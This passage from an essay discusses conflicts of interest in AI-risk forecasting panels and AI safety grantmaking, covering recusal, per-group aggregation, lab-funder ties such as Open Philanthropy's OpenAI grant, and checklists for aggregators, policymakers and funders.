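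Aggregators can also show how much the result depends on each group by recalculating it without that group. For the illustrative panel, an aggregator could report "6%, or between 3% and 10% depending on which group you leave out". A policymaker can use this range to see whether the dispute about employers matters for the decision. The range doesn't show how uncertain the true risk is, because all three groups could be wrong in the same direction.

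Recusal is more useful for the people who run a forecast than for those who take part in it. Suppose the question is whether any lab will lose control of a model by 2030. A lab employee writing the question could define "lose control" so narrowly that nothing would count, and a campaigner could define it so broadly that a minor fault would count. Someone with no stake can write the question after consulting both, and later judge whether the event happened. The employee and the campaigner can still give their forecasts, so their expertise isn't lost.

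### Grantmakers with ties to labs

The people who fund AI safety work and the people who build AI have often known each other for years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to help found Anthropic.

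Open Philanthropy's unusually frank disclosure let critics judge the relationships, but it couldn't show whether Open Philanthropy would have made the grant without them. An assessment by someone without those ties would have been better evidence.

In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, asked for public comments on a draft conflict-of-interest policy that dealt largely with fund managers' personal relationships with applicants. Such rules can deprive a small fund in a small field of expertise. If three of its five managers have close ties to an applicant and withdraw, the other two make the decision, and they may know the least about the work. The fund could ask the three for written assessments and add an outside specialist to the vote.

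Recusing staff doesn't help when the conflict belongs to the donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, helps distribute the money of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. If a donor's wealth depends on a lab's share price, so does the future budget of every group the donor supports, whoever decides on the grants. A charitable fund that receives a lab's shares can remove much of this conflict by selling them and investing in a broad range of companies. The fund loses no expertise this way, but it may not be able to sell the shares immediately, and it would miss any further rise in their price.

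A funder can also pay for independent checks on the labs. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) points out that both companies want external checks but are developing private oversight systems, so it is unclear who will regulate dangerous models. If a foundation or government chooses and pays the evaluator, the lab can't reward a favorable report with another contract. But the lab still controls access, and outsiders need time to learn what its staff already know, as METR did at Anthropic.

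### Checklists

For forecast aggregators:

- Record each expert's past employers, funders and shares as well as their current job. A current job can hide earlier ties to a lab.
- Take the median within each group before combining the groups, so that the largest group doesn't decide the result.
- Publish each group's figure if the group is large enough to protect its members' anonymity. Users who distrust one group can then make their own adjustment.
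- Recalculate the result without each group in turn and publish the range, because it shows how much depends on whom the user trusts.
- Have people with no stake in the outcome write the questions and decide how they turned out. This costs little, since everyone else can still forecast.

For policymakers:

- Check whether any plausible correction would change the decision. If a rule is worth having at 2% as well as at 10%, arguing about the experts' employers only delays it.
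- Publish panel members' declarations before the panel starts work. Ties that come to light later will look as if someone hid them.
- Choose a chair who doesn't depend financially on a lab or a campaign, since the chair influences which topics the panel covers and how it words its conclusions.
- Question lab staff about their models and safeguards, but leave the final estimate to people with less at stake. This keeps most of what the insiders know.
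- Ask the panel to publish its disagreements, because a consensus text can hide a split between members with different employers.

For funders:

- Disclose the donor's own investments in AI companies, and sell them where possible. Staff recusals can't remove a conflict that affects the whole budget.
- Ask managers with close ties to an applicant for a written assessment, then let others decide.
- Pay for an estimate from someone with no stake when a large grant depends on the level of risk. Any error in the estimate can carry over to the value of the grant.
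- Apply the same rules to ties with safety groups as to ties with labs. A manager whose friends run the applicant's organisation may find it as hard to turn down as one who owns shares in a lab.
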